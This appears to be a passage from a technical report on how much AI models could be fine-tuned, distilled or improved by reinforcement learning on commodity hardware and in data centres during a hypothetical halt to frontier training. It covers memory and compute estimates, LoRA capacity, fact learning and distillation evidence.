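| Weights at 8 bits | 8 GB | 70 GB | 1,000 GB |
| Weights at 4 bits, with scales | 4.3 GB | 38 GB | 540 GB |
| Full fine-tuning with Adam, before activations | 128 GB | 1,120 GB | 16,000 GB |

The next table compares these needs with three machines. The workstation has 128 GB of memory, the most available in a MacBook Pro. The phone is the iPhone 17 Pro that Geyko and colleagues used, which has 12 GB but stops any app that uses more than about 6 GB.

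| Machine | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics card, 32 GB | Runs even at 16 bits; trains adapters | Too large, even at 4 bits | Too large |
| Workstation, 128 GB | Runs at 16 bits; full fine-tuning only with a leaner recipe | Runs at 4 or 8 bits; trains adapters at 4 bits | Too large |
| Phone, about 6 GB usable | Runs at 4 bits; trains adapters on short texts only | Too large | Too large |

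The phone's entry for 8 billion parameters comes from a direct test by Geyko and colleagues, who trained an adapter for Qwen3-8B, one of Alibaba's open-weight models. Training on texts of up to 256 tokens used at most 5.6 GB of memory, but the phone's operating system stopped the run at 512 tokens. A trillion-parameter model would not fit in a machine with 512 GB of memory, even at 4 bits per parameter.

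### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, which takes little arithmetic per token for the model's size but is hard to fit in the memory of commodity hardware. Some layers of such a model contain many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router network sends each token to only a few of them. The arithmetic per token therefore depends on the active parameters, the ones that the token passes through. But the router may send the next token to different experts, so the machine has to keep all of them in memory it can read quickly.

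Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active for each token. It needs less than a third as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary 70-billion-parameter model, but more than three times the memory. At 4 bits its weights take about 127 GB, which would leave no room for the cache on the 128 GB workstation.

Mixture-of-experts models suit machines with plenty of memory and modest processors. The processor has to read a model's active weights from memory to produce each token, and a mixture-of-experts model has far fewer active weights than an ordinary model of the same total size. A single graphics card has fast arithmetic but little memory. Epoch AI counts only models whose full weights fit on the card, and acknowledges that this biases its comparison away from mixture-of-experts models. These models tend to do better than ordinary models with the same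 number of active parameters, but worse than ordinary models with the same total number of parameters.

### How long training takes

A simple rule gives the compute needed for a training run. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which costs 2 FLOP. The backward pass then does two calculations of the same size at every layer. One finds how the loss depends on the layer's inputs, which the layer before it needs. The other finds how the loss depends on the layer's weights, which the optimiser needs. Together they cost 4 FLOP, so a model with N parameters trained on D tokens takes about

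training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

For a mixture-of-experts model, N is the number of active parameters. The rule leaves out attention, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another. Attention takes a lot of computation in long texts, but it took less than 1% of the time at the lengths Geyko and colleagues used, up to about 1,000 tokens.

Adapters save much less compute than memory. Training doesn't compute gradients for the frozen weights, which cuts compute from 6 FLOP per parameter per token to about 4. Backpropagation still has to run through the whole frozen model to reach the adapters in the early layers. Gradient checkpointing adds a second forward pass, which brings the total back to 6.

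Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens, about as much text as several hundred novels, takes 6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 10⁸ = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. If a good consumer card sustains 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, about a twentieth of the H100's peak, the run takes 96,000 seconds, or about 27 hours. Even at half that speed, a hobbyist could finish in a little over two days.

At the same speed, one card performs about 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year. That is enough to train the 8-billion-parameter model on 33 billion tokens, which is a lot for fine-tuning but little for continued pretraining. One card would need more than 25 years to train even this small model on the 840 billion tokens that DeepSeek added for V3.1. It would need over six years to reach 10²² FLOP, the level above which the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires approval.

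Frontier training takes far more compute. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, though it marks the figure as speculative. One card would need about 317,000 years to do that much computation. A team allowed to use one hundredth of the original compute to change the weights would still need about 3,200 card-years. To finish in a year, it would have to buy 3,200 cards, which few private owners could do. At $2,500 each, the cards would cost $8 million, not counting electricity or the computers to house them.

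The allowance is much smaller for models that people can download. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, trained its open-weight Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One hundredth of that is 37 card-years, which a few dozen enthusiasts could supply in a year if computing power were the only constraint. *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks*, a Tom's Hardware article, reports that more than 60,000 consumer cards are active daily on the rental network Salad. Under the same assumption, those cards could supply even 3,200 card-years in under three weeks. However, splitting one model across so many machines is difficult.

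### Training on a phone

Phones matter because there are so many of them and they hold personal data that people may not want to send elsewhere. But when used for training, they are slow, overheat, and run short of memory. Typical phones in 2025 had 4 to 16 GB of memory, according to *MobileFineTuner*.

Geyko and colleagues measured complete training runs on the iPhone 17 Pro. They trained adapters for SmolLM3-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on one person's past product reviews to predict that person's ratings. The phone started at about 166 tokens per second, but within minutes it heated up and slowed to a steady 83 to 89. By the 6-FLOP rule, the slower speed is about 1.5 × 10¹² FLOP per second, or roughly 3% of the speed assumed for the graphics card. At that pace the phone would take 13 days to process 100 million tokens, while the card would take 10 hours with the same model.

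The phone completed fewer steps per hour on every schedule with cooling pauses than it did when training continuously, even though it recovered most of its speed within six minutes of rest. A one-second pause after each step reduced the hourly total by 8 to 9%, and two minutes of rest after every ten minutes of training reduced it by 11 to 12%. The phone was already running at the highest power it could dissipate as heat.

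Training used about 0.04 joules per token, so a full battery lasted for around 1.3 million tokens. Three passes over a history of 405 reviews took 1.74 hours and used 47% of a charge. With 987 reviews, the battery ran out a little over halfway through. The app also had to stay open with the screen on, because the phone's operating system does not let background apps keep using the graphics processor. This kind of training would probably happen overnight, with the phone on a charger.

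Part of the slowness came from software. Geyko and colleagues found that the backward pass was taking about twice as long as it should, and traced the problem to Apple's machine-learning library. The library contained a fast routine for this step, but the routine had errors and the program never called it. After they repaired it, a complete run was 1.47 times faster and used a third less energy. Only one of ten other software packages they examined had an equivalent fast routine. People could still find and fix such problems during a halt, although each fix would improve performance only once.

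Phones can also trade speed for memory. Song and Tang of Apple left the compressed weights in the phone's storage and loaded them one block at a time. On an iPhone 15 Pro Max, this let them train adapters for models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters in about 1 GB of memory or less. A step on 256 tokens took 18 seconds for a 3-billion-parameter model, or about 14 tokens per second. That is much slower than the other experiment, though their phone was two generations older. They timed only ten repetitions, so the figure may not include the slowdown from heat.

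### Training without backpropagation

Some training methods avoid the backward pass. The best known, MeZO, shifts all the trainable weights slightly in a random direction, runs the model, then shifts them the opposite way and runs it again. It compares the two losses and moves the weights in the direction that gave the lower one. This needs little more memory than running the model, but learning is slow because each step tests only one random direction among millions.

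Song and Tang compared MeZO with ordinary backpropagation on predicting Wikipedia text. They measured learning on a server, where backpropagation ran for 1,000 steps and MeZO for 100,000. They measured memory and time per step on the phone. Multiplying the time per step by the number of steps gives a rough estimate of how long each run would take on the phone.

| Model | Backpropagation: memory | Backpropagation: 1,000 steps | MeZO: memory | MeZO: 100,000 steps |
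|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 320 MB | 1.1 hours | 319 MB | 3.1 days |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 662 MB | 5.0 hours | 554 MB | 11.9 days |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1,029 MB | 7.9 hours | 962 MB | 19.5 days |

MeZO still ended with a higher loss on every model. Improved versions learned faster but did not catch up either.

*On-Device Fine-Tuning via Backprop-Free Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) argues that the approach suits devices with little memory and plenty of time. Without backpropagation, a device can train a larger model in the same memory, and the larger model can end up more accurate. That advantage depends on backpropagation needing far more memory, but in Song and Tang's implementation it needed at most about 20% more, so avoiding it would save little.

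The gap is smaller on simple tasks. *AGZO* (2026) reports results for a 1-billion-parameter model on six short language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. The average score was 0.593 without training, 0.703 with MeZO, 0.709 with an improved method and 0.738 with backpropagation. The improved method achieved about 80% of backpropagation's gain. The model was trained on a graphics processor, so the scores do not show how long training would take on a phone.

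### How far the available models trail the frontier

People using commodity hardware can adapt only models whose weights they have. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026).

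Epoch AI compares the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so "four months" may make the gap sound smaller than it is. The difference in points is also more useful for considering a halt, because a lag in months estimates how soon open models would normally catch up, and a halt would stop the new training runs they need to do that.

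The strongest open-weight models are generally too large to run on one consumer graphics card. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how far the models that do fit lag behind the frontier.

| Measure | Average lag of models that fit on one card |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combination of benchmarks | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences | 12.4 months |

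One model included in these averages is LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B. It scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, almost matching the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had reached seven months earlier. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. The longer lag on LM Arena, where people compare answers directly, fits that warning.

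In Epoch AI's 2026 table, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, listed as a 35-billion-parameter model, scored 144.9 on the Capabilities Index in February 2026. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 about ten months earlier, in April 2025. A model of Qwen's listed size would fit on a 32 GB card at 4 bits, so the lag still seems to be about a year or less. This is only one model, and its score could plausibly be between 141 and 151.

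Progress on machines with more memory has also been quick. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a Hugging Face community article, tracks the best open model that could run on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the best model's score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 to 47, while the laptop's maximum memory stayed the same. The article describes this as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months, but doubling a score on this index doesn't mean doubling intelligence. The last model in the series, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fits on the laptop only if many of its weights are compressed to about 2 bits. If the score of 47 is for the uncompressed model, the laptop version is probably somewhat worse.

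The laptop's memory did not change, so nearly all of that improvement came from new models. The same is largely true of gaming cards. Epoch AI attributes the short lag to growing training runs for open models, distillation and better cards. A halt would end the growth in training runs, and distillation could continue only on a small scale on commodity hardware. People would start with models roughly a year behind the frontier, and better cards would mainly let them run larger models that already exist.

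### Fine-tuning closed models

The developer of a closed model can let customers fine-tune it without giving them the weights. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains an adapted version on its own servers, and the customer pays to use it. For a while this let outsiders adapt some of the strongest models, but most of these services are closing.

According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company stopped offering self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations on 7 May 2026. On 2 July it also excluded organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers cannot start new training jobs from 6 January 2027, but they can use their existing fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the base models. OpenAI scheduled the fine-tuned versions of several models, including GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini, for shutdown on 23 October 2026.

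The other ways to fine-tune closed models are limited. Microsoft kept offering fine-tuning of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on its own cloud service and promised to continue until at least the end of September 2026. Toppin (2026), in *Models are plateauing, Capabilities are becoming a commodity*, wrote in May that Google was the only major developer still offering self-serve fine-tuning of current closed models. Anthropic's only option was Claude 3 Haiku, a small, old model, through Amazon. Toppin sees these closures as an attempt to make customers more dependent on each company's own products, though OpenAI does not give this reason on its page.

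These are business decisions, and companies might reverse them after a halt. A company with no new base model to sell would have more reason to adapt its old ones for paying customers. That could happen only in the data-centre case, because the training runs on the developer's servers. In the commodity case, the best closed models would be unavailable unless their developers released the weights or someone stole them, and even then few private machines could hold them.

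## What fine-tuning on examples can and cannot change

Fine-tuning on commodity hardware mostly means training an adapter on examples, which a gaming card can do for a small model in about a day. This training easily changes the style of a model's answers and improves its skill in a narrow field fairly well. It is a poor way to add facts, and there is little evidence that it raises general ability unless a stronger model supplies the examples.

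### How supervised fine-tuning works

Supervised fine-tuning starts from pairs of a prompt x and a response y that the trainer wants the model to give. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) states the standard loss as

L = −Σ ln p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where the sum runs over all pairs. The computer passes the prompt and the response through the model together, and each correct token of the response contributes the negative logarithm of its probability, as in log-perplexity. Suppose a response has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Their losses are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, so the third token contributes about three quarters of the total and has the most room to improve. The optimiser then shifts the weights slightly to lower the loss and moves on to the next batch. One pass through all the examples is an epoch.

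Fine-tuning on examples uses the same next-token prediction as pretraining, but with different text and a loss that counts only the response. At every position the model receives the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have written something else. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) calls this teacher forcing. In use, the model has to continue from its own text, including its mistakes, and ordinary fine-tuning gives it no practice at that.

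### How much an adapter can hold

In practice, LoRA multiplies the product of its two thin matrices by a scaling factor before adding it to the frozen weights:

W' = W + (α/r) × B × A

Here r is the rank and α is a constant that sets the strength of the adapter. Training usually starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so their product is zero and at first the adapted model behaves exactly like the original.

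For a matrix with d rows and k columns, an adapter of rank r has r × (d + k) parameters instead of d × k. The table applies this formula to one of the 32 layers in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately, hold most of the weights.

| Matrices in one layer | Size of each | Original weights | Adapter at rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention: query and output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 33.6 million | 262,144 |
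| Attention: key and value | 4,096 × 1,024 | 8.4 million | 163,840 |
| Feed-forward: three matrices | 4,096 × 14,336 | 176.2 million | 884,736 |
| Whole layer | | 218.1 million | 1,310,720 |

The adapter has 0.6% as many parameters as the layer, and adapters for all 32 layers have about 42 million in total. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025, gives a rough way to judge whether that is enough. Earlier research found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, and memorising typical training text takes about 1 bit per token. The rank-16 adapter could therefore memorise about 84 million tokens. This is a cautious estimate, because learning a general pattern should take less capacity than memorising every example.

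To test the idea, Thinking Machines trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with adapters of ranks from 1 to 512 on two public datasets, one of instructions and one of worked reasoning. They tuned the learning rate, the size of each training step, separately for every setting. High-rank adapters lowered the loss along almost the same curve as full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights. Lower-rank adapters followed the curve at first, then fell behind as they ran out of capacity, which happened sooner at smaller ranks.

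LoRA matched full fine-tuning only with a few choices that early users often got wrong. The adapters had to cover the feed-forward matrices. At about 250 million parameters each, adapters on attention alone did worse than adapters on the feed-forward matrices alone. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Large batches also hurt LoRA more than they hurt full fine-tuning, and a higher rank did not fix that.

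Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) had earlier reported less favourable results in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama 2 7B on programming and mathematics, once with up to 20 billion tokens of ordinary text and once with much smaller sets of questions and answers. They tested programming on HumanEval, 164 short Python tasks, and mathematics on GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems. These are the best scores at rank 256, the highest rank they tried.

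| Training data | Test | Adapter | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens of code | HumanEval | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers | HumanEval | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Up to 20 billion tokens of mathematical web pages | GSM8K | 20.3% | 29.3% |
| 103 million tokens of mathematical questions and answers | GSM8K | 63.4% | 64.2% |

Capacity explains the two large gaps well, but the smaller runs less well. A rank-256 adapter for this model has about 640 million parameters, so it can store about 1.3 billion bits, while 20 billion tokens hold perhaps fifteen times as much. A rank-64 adapter should have had ample room for 73 million tokens, yet after four epochs it scored only 41.7% on HumanEval. The training settings may have been poor, or models with nearly equal loss, which is what Thinking Machines measured, may still differ in how well they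 solve problems.

Most private collections of examples contain far fewer than a billion tokens. At that size, a well-configured adapter performs almost as well as full fine-tuning, and the base model and the examples limit the result.

### Whether fine-tuning only brings out what pretraining put in

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) make the strongest claim about that limit in *LIMA*. Their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while later training teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 65 billion parameters on exactly 1,000 prompts and responses, or about 750,000 tokens. The 15 epochs of training come to about 4.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which a consumer graphics card could do in about a day if the model fitted in its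 memory.

Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other systems. They judged LIMA's equal or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. LIMA also beat the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. But people's preferences are a weak test of capability, because a fluent, well-organised answer can win a comparison without being correct. The study also did not measure how well LIMA solved hard problems.

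*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) tested several Llama and Mistral models on tasks with right and wrong answers. Their performance in mathematics, programming, instruction following and multi-step reasoning kept improving as a power law in the number of fine-tuning examples. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". However, returns diminish steeply under a power law. If each doubling of the examples removed a tenth of the remaining errors, a thousandfold increase would remove about 65% of the original errors.

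Part of this dispute comes from the vagueness of "knowledge" and "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced both words with a length. The complexity of a task T at a score δ, given a model with weights θ, is the length of the shortest program that reaches that score when it has access to the model:

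C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P with θ ≥ δ }

The program's length includes any prompt, training examples or adapter it contains. Under the hypothesis, many tasks that would need a very long program without a pretrained model need only a short one with it.

On some tasks, a base model needs very little added information to do well. Unmodified base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, but a program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the open model Olmo3 32B to 72.2%. So small a program holds too little information to teach arithmetic, so the base model must already have had nearly everything the task requires. A program of 151 kilobytes reached only 78.4%, and much longer ones brought no substantial improvement.

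The same experiments don't rule out real learning during post-training. The best program that Vergara-Browne and colleagues found for the base version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, scored 58.4% on GSM8K, while the post-trained version scored 82.8%. SmolLM3's developers had included GSM8K's training problems in post-training, which may explain part of the gain. The measured program lengths are also upper bounds, because nobody can prove that a shorter program doesn't exist.

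So the hypothesis holds for format and style but is too strong for skill in a narrow field. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) asks the more useful question of whether training makes accessible behaviour more likely or makes new behaviour reachable. Fine-tuning can make new behaviour reachable if the demonstrations are good enough, because they may contain solutions the model would not have produced.

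Pretraining makes a base model better at almost everything, whereas the experiments above improved the skills in their examples. To get broad improvement from fine-tuning, developers cover many fields at once. The first stage of post-training for Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses examples from mathematics, programming, science, tool use, creative writing and several other areas. This produces a more capable general assistant, but someone has to find or generate good examples for each field.

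### Why new facts are hard to teach

Examples work worst for teaching facts. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, first tested which facts a Google model, PaLM 2-S, could already recall. They asked it each factual question with ten different sets of worked examples, took its most probable answer and 16 random samples for each set, and classed the fact as unknown if none of those answers was correct. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

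The model fitted the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Once it had fitted them, it gave more wrong answers elsewhere. A linear formula accounted for 86% of the variation in test accuracy:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has fitted, and U is the same share for unknown facts. If half the set is known and half unknown, the formula predicts 40.6% accuracy when the model has fitted only the known half, and 36.4% when it has fitted everything. Stopping training early avoids most of the damage, but only because the model hasn't yet learned the new facts. When Gekhman and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts alone for 50 epochs, its accuracy on facts it had previously answered reliably fell from 96% at the early stopping point to 56%.

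Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found a large part of the cause and a remedy. They fine-tuned small open models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tracked the models' performance on a separate set of known facts that was not in the training data. The figures are for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Method | New facts learned | Separate known facts still correct |
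|---|---|---|
| Train all weights | 95% | 78% |
| Train feed-forward matrices only | 94% | 78% |
| Train attention only | 1% | 93% |
| Train all weights with self-distillation | About as many | 91% |
| Train all weights on known facts only | None offered | 96% |

In self-distillation, the trainer first fine-tunes the model briefly on known facts and keeps a frozen copy. The trainer then continues training on all the facts, penalizing the model when its probabilities drift from the copy's. Penalizing changes to the weights worked much less well, as did LoRA, so using an adapter doesn't solve the problem.

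To find the mechanism, Kaplan and colleagues taught models invented facts. Facts about places with plausible names damaged the models' answers about real places, and more of these facts did more damage. Facts about random strings of characters did almost no damage, even when there were a million of them. So the damage came from new facts interfering with similar stored facts, not from a lack of capacity.

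Fine-tuned models also recall new facts more easily than they reason with them. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a Llama 2 model answered questions similar to its new training examples but didn't reason reliably about the same material.

Retrieval avoids interference because it does not change the model's weights. A program converts each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the question, and puts the closest documents into the model's context. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) compared retrieval with fine-tuning on 910 multiple-choice questions about events after the models' training had ended. Mistral 7B scored 48% unaided, 50% after fine-tuning on the relevant articles, and 59% after fine-tuning on ten paraphrases of each. With retrieval and no fine-tuning, it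 scored 88%. Adding fine-tuning to retrieval lowered the score to between 81% and 83%. Retrieved documents are also easy to correct or delete.

That large advantage came partly from too little training text. In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a 70-billion-parameter model turn 265 long stories, about 1.6 million tokens, into up to 700 million tokens of new documents and questions with explained answers. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on this mixture correctly answered 67% of questions about the stories without the stories in its prompt, slightly more than the original model did with retrieval. A refined version of the method beat retrieval in five of six combinations of model and subject. Combining the trained models with retrieval worked better still, with an average relative improvement of 9.1% over retrieval alone.

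This training would take a modest amount of a data centre's computing time. On one consumer card, the 6-FLOP rule gives about eight days for 700 million tokens, not counting the time to write the synthetic text, and the card has only enough memory to train an adapter. Smaller models also need more synthetic text. Han and colleagues estimate that a 14-billion-parameter model matches retrieval after training on 102 times as many synthetic tokens as the original text contains, while a 1.7-billion-parameter model needs 813 times as many. Retrieval remains the sensible choice for facts that change or that users rarely need.

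### Forgetting, and pretraining under another name

Interference affects skills as well as facts. Biderman and colleagues tested models they had trained on programming for everyday reasoning and grade-school science. After 20 billion tokens of code, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 54.5% and the rank-256 adapter 61.7%. Long training on programming questions lowered the fully fine-tuned model's average to 41.4%, compared with 50.9% for a rank-64 adapter. Training on mathematics caused less forgetting, with little difference between the two methods.

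Adapters usually cause less forgetting than full fine-tuning, but not always. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found less forgetting with adapters even when both methods fitted the new task equally well, but adapters forgot more at high learning rates. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) still measured a substantial loss with plain LoRA, and recovered about four percentage points by penalising changes that mattered to the old skills. Someone who keeps adapting one model to new fields therefore can't count on the gains adding up. It's safer to keep a separate adapter for each field and load the relevant one for each task.

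Another remedy is to mix general text back into the training data, which gradually turns fine-tuning into pretraining. Trainers normally continue pretraining with a low learning rate to protect what the model already knows, but then it learns little that is new. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025), researchers tried to teach an 8-billion-parameter Llama model large parts of Wikipedia, using varied study texts generated from the articles. Accuracy kept rising as they increased the generated text to 4 billion words, but accuracy on their original set of articles fell as they added more of Wikipedia. In their larger runs, they used a learning rate 30 times that of ordinary fine-tuning and added generic pretraining text. Apart from their starting point and size, these runs were effectively pretraining.

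Such runs vary enormously in size relative to the original pretraining. Han and colleagues' 700 million tokens are about 0.005% of the 15 trillion on which Meta trained Llama 3.1. Biderman and colleagues' 20 billion are 1% of Llama 2's training text, and the run for DeepSeek's V3.1 was 6% of the original pretraining. A team allowed to use 1% of Llama 3.1 8B's original compute could train it on another 150 billion tokens. This would take one consumer graphics card about four and a half years, but a data centre could finish it in days. That is enough text to teach a model a language or a profession thoroughly, but no one has shown that it would make a model as capable as a new generation.

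### Distillation from a stronger model

Biderman and colleagues found that the small sets of questions and answers improved test scores far more than 20 billion tokens of ordinary text did. This was partly because the questions resembled the tests, and partly because stronger models had helped write them. GPT-4 had made the programming problems harder, and GPT-3.5 had reworded the math problems.

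The simplest form of distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's answers, usually after filtering out the bad ones. It works quickly because the teacher's text shows a full solution, which the student would otherwise have to find by chance, and gives a training signal at every token. In on-policy distillation, which *Nemotron-Cascade 2* applies in several fields, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token, so the student also learns what to do after its own mistakes.

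Fine-tuning small open models on ChatGPT's answers taught them its confident style but not its accuracy. Many groups tried this in 2023 and announced that their models had nearly caught up with ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such models in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). Crowd workers rated the imitations highly, but on tests of knowledge and programming they closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the copied answers covered well. Using a larger base model helped more than adding more copied answers.

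Reasoning transferred much better. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned several open models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. One of them, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, scored 73% on the 2024 AIME, close to R1's 80%. A Qwen base model of the same size scored only 47% when DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to it directly. That May, DeepSeek trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on reasoning by the updated R1. DeepSeek reported that this model scored 86% on the same competition, 10 points more than Alibaba's post-trained version and 5 points less than the updated R1. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond it scored 61%, about the same as Alibaba's version and 20 points less than the updated R1.

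The student models of 2025 were trained to imitate long worked solutions, often to problems whose answers a program could check, instead of short replies on every subject. They also started from better base models. Thinking Machines point out that Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 on data that improve their mathematics, so fine-tuning may have partly drawn out skills the base models already had, rather than transferring new ones. The flat GPQA score fits the rest of the evidence, since scientific knowledge depends on facts that a small model has never stored.

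Under a halt, no better teachers would appear, so the best existing one would limit most of what fine-tuning on examples can achieve. Students could catch up with the frontier in the skills that transfer, but they couldn't pass it by copying. In the data-centre case, developers could use their strongest closed models as teachers. In the commodity case, people would have the open-weight models they could run and whatever text the closed ones had written before the halt.

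The limit is not strict, partly because the strongest model doesn't always write the best training data. Han and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter model wrote questions and answers that were hardly more useful than those of an 8-billion-parameter model, although its documents were clearly better. They also cite research in which QwQ-32B, a fairly small reasoning model, wrote better training data for mathematics and programming than DeepSeek-R1.

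A student model can outperform its teacher when its training includes information from another source. In *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023), Hsieh and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter model on correct labels and on explanations written by Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the student beat PaLM, which had seen only a few examples in its prompt. Private documents can also supply such information. A small model trained on a company's archive can answer questions that no teacher could answer without access to the archive.

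A model can learn from its own answers if there is a reliable way to check them. If it solves a certain kind of problem once in ten attempts, sixteen attempts will include at least one correct solution 81% of the time. Fine-tuning on the correct solutions makes the model more likely to solve such problems at the first attempt. In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model on its own explanations that led to correct answers, and it roughly matched a fine-tuned model 30 times its size on common-sense questions. Improvement stops without new problems or a good filter. When Han and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on questions and answers it had written itself, improvement levelled off by about 350 million tokens. The method also cannot help with problems the model never solves, and it helps little in subjects where no program can tell a right answer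 from a wrong one.

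## What reinforcement learning can add to a fixed model

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards lets a model learn from its own correct answers on a large scale, and DeepSeek relied on it to make R1. It makes a model much more reliable at problems it already solves occasionally. Researchers disagree about whether it can also teach a model to solve problems it never could before, and the answer affects how much models could still improve after a halt to pretraining.

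### From a group of answers to new weights

The trainer starts with a collection of problems and a checker, a program that scores answers. In mathematics the checker compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs tests on the code. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, often 8 or 16, picking tokens at random according to their probabilities so that the answers differ. The checker gives each answer a reward r, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The trainer then compares each reward with the group's average. In GRPO, a common version of the method, answer i gets the advantage

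Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The optimiser raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for those in answers with a negative one. If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one of the eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65, so a correct answer changes the weights more when correct answers are rare.

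Nobody has to write solutions for reinforcement learning, and the model trains on its own text, including its mistakes. But the model learns little from each answer. Supervised fine-tuning gives a signal at every token, while a checker that only passes or fails an answer gives at most one bit of information, even if the answer is thousands of tokens long.

### Problems that give no signal

Researchers usually measure what a model can reach by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

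pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A problem that a model solves 1% of the time has a pass@256 of about 92%. If p is zero, pass@k stays at zero however many answers the model writes. Since nobody knows p, researchers draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k answers picked from the n include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n.

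The same arithmetic determines which problems a model can learn from. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that when every answer in a group fails, every reward equals the average. All the advantages are then zero, so the rewards for that problem don't change the weights. With groups of 16, a problem the model solves 1% of the time produces at least one correct answer in 15% of groups, which is enough to start learning from. A problem it solves once in a million attempts would almost never produce one. Larger groups help, and *Aryabhata 2* (2026) uses them in its last stage of training. A group of 256 would include a correct answer to the 1% problem 92% of the time, but the model would have to write 16 times as much text.

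### The evidence for a ceiling

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument for a ceiling on what reinforcement learning can add. It compares models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The mathematics models were Llama 3.1 8B and versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

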